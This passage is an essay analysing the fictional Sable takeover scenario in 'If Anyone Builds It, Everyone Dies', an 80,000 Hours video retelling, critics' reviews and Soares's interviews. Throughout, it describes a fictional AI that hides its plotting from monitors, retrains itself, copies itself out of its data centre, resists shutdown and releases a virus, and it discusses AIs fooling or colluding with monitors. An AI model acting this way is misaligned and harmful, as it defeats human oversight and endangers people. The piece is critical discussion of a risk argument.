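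This corrects the impression that their own example might give, but readers have to go online to find it. Mark Huntington, a physician who reviewed the book in *Family Medicine* (2026), mentions that its chapters include QR links to further material. The main disclaimer is in the book itself. In a short coda after the story's last chapter, the authors tell readers that the details are illustrations and that only the ending is a prediction. An attentive reader will therefore take the virus as an example of the "for instance" kind, but she would have to read the online supplement to learn that the authors slowed the story down to make it easier to believe.

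### A retelling with a list of changes

In March 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026), which announced the release on 10 March, calls the retelling "our spin on that scenario". Aric Floyd, who presents the video, had interviewed Soares for five hours. The video also includes interviews with a congressman, a former White House adviser on AI and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose views of the book differ.

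In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context lists eight changes it made in its own retelling. It gives two main reasons for them: simplicity, because it had about 40 minutes for both the story and the book's arguments, and similarity to current AI systems.

The video also changes the language Sable thinks in, from the book's lists of 16,384 numbers, which people can't read and which Sable mostly reasons in, to tokens, the words and pieces of words that chatbots produce. Viewers will find this Sable easier to recognise, but the change makes the company's failure to notice its plotting harder to explain. In the book, an alarm fails to go off because Sable has drifted into a new way of thinking. If Sable plots in readable words, the story needs a different explanation.

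The book's Sable is one enormous mind, which the book compares to 200,000 brains that share their memories and whatever they learn. In sixteen hours it produces more than a trillion of the lists of numbers it thinks in. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that many words. The video's makers also replaced this single mind with many separate copies, which is how today's models run. This change brings the story closer to Karnofsky's argument from numbers, and to his premise that the copies would take the same side.

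A third change simplifies how Sable influences its later versions. It retrains itself directly instead of repeating thoughts and waiting for Galvanic's training to strengthen them.

AI in Context says its changes to Sable are not a criticism of the book's realism. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous without any major new invention, which is an argument from weaker assumptions. They don't say they made Sable more familiar so that viewers would believe in it.

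All eight changes concern how Sable thinks, remembers, copies itself or uses other versions of itself. The last one covers the specialised version that designs the virus in the book, but not the choice of a virus. The makers mention the pandemic's several waves only in passing, as an example of the kind of plot they simplified.

The list is a good answer to the charge that the makers quietly altered the book, because it quotes the original for each change and gives a reason. But a critic of tailored examples would ask whether the story matches what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. None of the eight entries mentions that the two made their own version slower than they thought it might be, or that nanotechnology is the example Yudkowsky usually gives.

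She could find out from the video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, which links to the book's supplement, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and several critiques. The page also has a section on how realistic the story is. It lists sources on self-improvement, biological risk, resistance to being shut down and scheming, but none on nanotechnology. The effect of this openness depends on how many viewers follow the links, a figure the makers have not published.

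Simon Newstead, an early viewer commenting under Messinger and Floyd's announcement, praised the video's production but couldn't see why the virus stopped at 10% of the population, or why Sable acted as it did in the extinction section. His confusion is understandable. In the book, the limited death toll makes sense because Sable still needs workers, and a viewer who misses this will wonder why it didn't kill more people. Another commenter, Jacob Peacock, thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the makers had tested it on one.

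### How reviewers took the story

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats this misunderstanding. It calls the story a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and the book's argument "not well developed", and says that Sable kills off humanity with a "mega-cancer". But in the book, the cancers give Sable control, and later events kill the survivors. If a professional reviewer can reduce the story to its virus, many casual readers probably will too, and they will remember the familiar mechanism and forget the one the authors expect.

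Kraus (2025) gives the most detailed criticism of the story's realism in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare. He finds the story engaging and accepts that a superintelligence might greatly speed up science. But he thinks inventing microscopic self-replicating factories could still be very hard, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

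Most of his objections concern the people in the story. He writes that Galvanic does no real safety testing and that hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks and blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He calls these assumptions "unrealistic today" and thinks they will be even less plausible by the time an AI is as capable as Sable.

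Kraus is too hard on Galvanic, which in the book trains its AIs not to escape and has tested half a dozen techniques for this on earlier models. His point about the plague is much stronger. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gives it some support, since the agents went unnoticed for days rather than years, although Sable is far more capable than those agents. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed the story down so that readers would find the technology believable. But a longer takeover requires people to miss what is happening more often, which Kraus found hard to believe.

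Kraus also treats the obstacles in the story as a list of things to fix. Companies could protect their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap, fast AIs could read everything a more powerful one writes. Yudkowsky and Soares can respond to the point about laboratories that they expect Sable to find another route. Monitoring is harder for them to dismiss, since it might expose many routes at once. They would have to argue that a superintelligence could fool the monitors or win them over, and he notes that they do expect AIs to collude.

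A reader with a background in social science and national security raised different doubts in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. The reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares "entirely sincere", and more convincing because their proposal would cost AI companies money. The book moved the reviewer towards worrying about extinction but did not convince them.

Their objections are mostly about what Sable wants. They ask why an AI with unpredictable desires should reliably want to survive, and why it should care about the numbers that define it when people don't regard a clone as themselves. They also ask why there should be no period in which an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. For example, they imagine an AI of roughly human intelligence with superhuman hacking skills that fakes a missile attack to start a nuclear war, and that might or might not succeed.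 These objections don't depend on the virus, so a more credible weapon wouldn't have answered them.

In his favourable review, Huntington treats the story as the authors intended, as one of countless possible scenarios. He repeats their point that they are predicting the outcome, not how it will come about. As a physician, he is better placed than most reviewers to judge the story's virus, which causes twelve kinds of cancer, but he doesn't assess it.

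SuperSummary's guide observes that the disclaimer, by calling Sable's methods illustrative, also heads off critics who would attack the story's technical details. This is fair to the authors, who never claimed that the details were right. It also means that a critic who wants to change the authors' minds has to argue with Part I, since refuting the virus would achieve very little.

Nanotechnology came up in the reviews anyway. In his Guardian review of the book, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari listed this among failed predictions of catastrophe, but added that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right. The failed prediction was about timing and doesn't show that such machines are impossible. But it does show that an author with a long public record gains little by keeping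 an example out of the takeover scene, since a reviewer can still find what he said years earlier.

### What Soares says in interviews

Soares can usually answer questions about extinction without describing a weapon. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked him for the basic argument. Soares said that an AI with strange drives would rearrange the world for its own purposes and that people would "die as a side effect". He then offered to discuss any of five further questions, the last being "how would they kill us?" Greenberg summarised the argument, and the conversation moved on to why AIs might want the wrong things.

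When Greenberg later asked what would happen if such an AI became able to remake the world, Soares compared people to ants that die under skyscrapers. He said the AI would collect more sunlight and run more computers until it left no room for anyone. This is roughly the book's last chapter in everyday language. The answer is sincere, because Soares expects the AI's construction projects to be fatal, and he can give it without defending either nanotechnology or a virus.

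The answer works well for a listener who wonders why an AI would kill people it doesn't hate, but it is much less persuasive to one who doubts that the AI could win, because ants, unlike people, have no army and can't switch off the bulldozer. Greenberg raised that doubt when he asked why people couldn't just unplug the AI. Soares replied that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was too late, escape its data centre and make smaller versions of itself that could run on other computers. He again described the early steps without naming a weapon.

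In the book, Sable becomes a superintelligence by improving itself, but when asked, Soares said this kind of self-improvement was "not central at all" to his thesis. He finds it plausible, but somewhat less so for today's AIs, which he thinks may be too tangled to understand themselves. He did call it central that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. He mostly relies on the same point to answer the semi-outsider's question about survival, since an AI that no longer exists can't pursue its goals.

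Later in the interview, Soares criticised people who tone down their warnings, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Soares said that Hinton has told world leaders there is at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, but that Hinton's own figure is nearer 50% and he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Hinton had explained this in a public interview, much as Yudkowsky and Soares explained on their website that they had slowed their story down. But listeners take a probability as a report of what the speaker believes, so a lowered one misinforms anybody who hasn't heard the explanation. The story comes with a notice saying it isn't a prediction, so readers have less reason to take it as a report of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.
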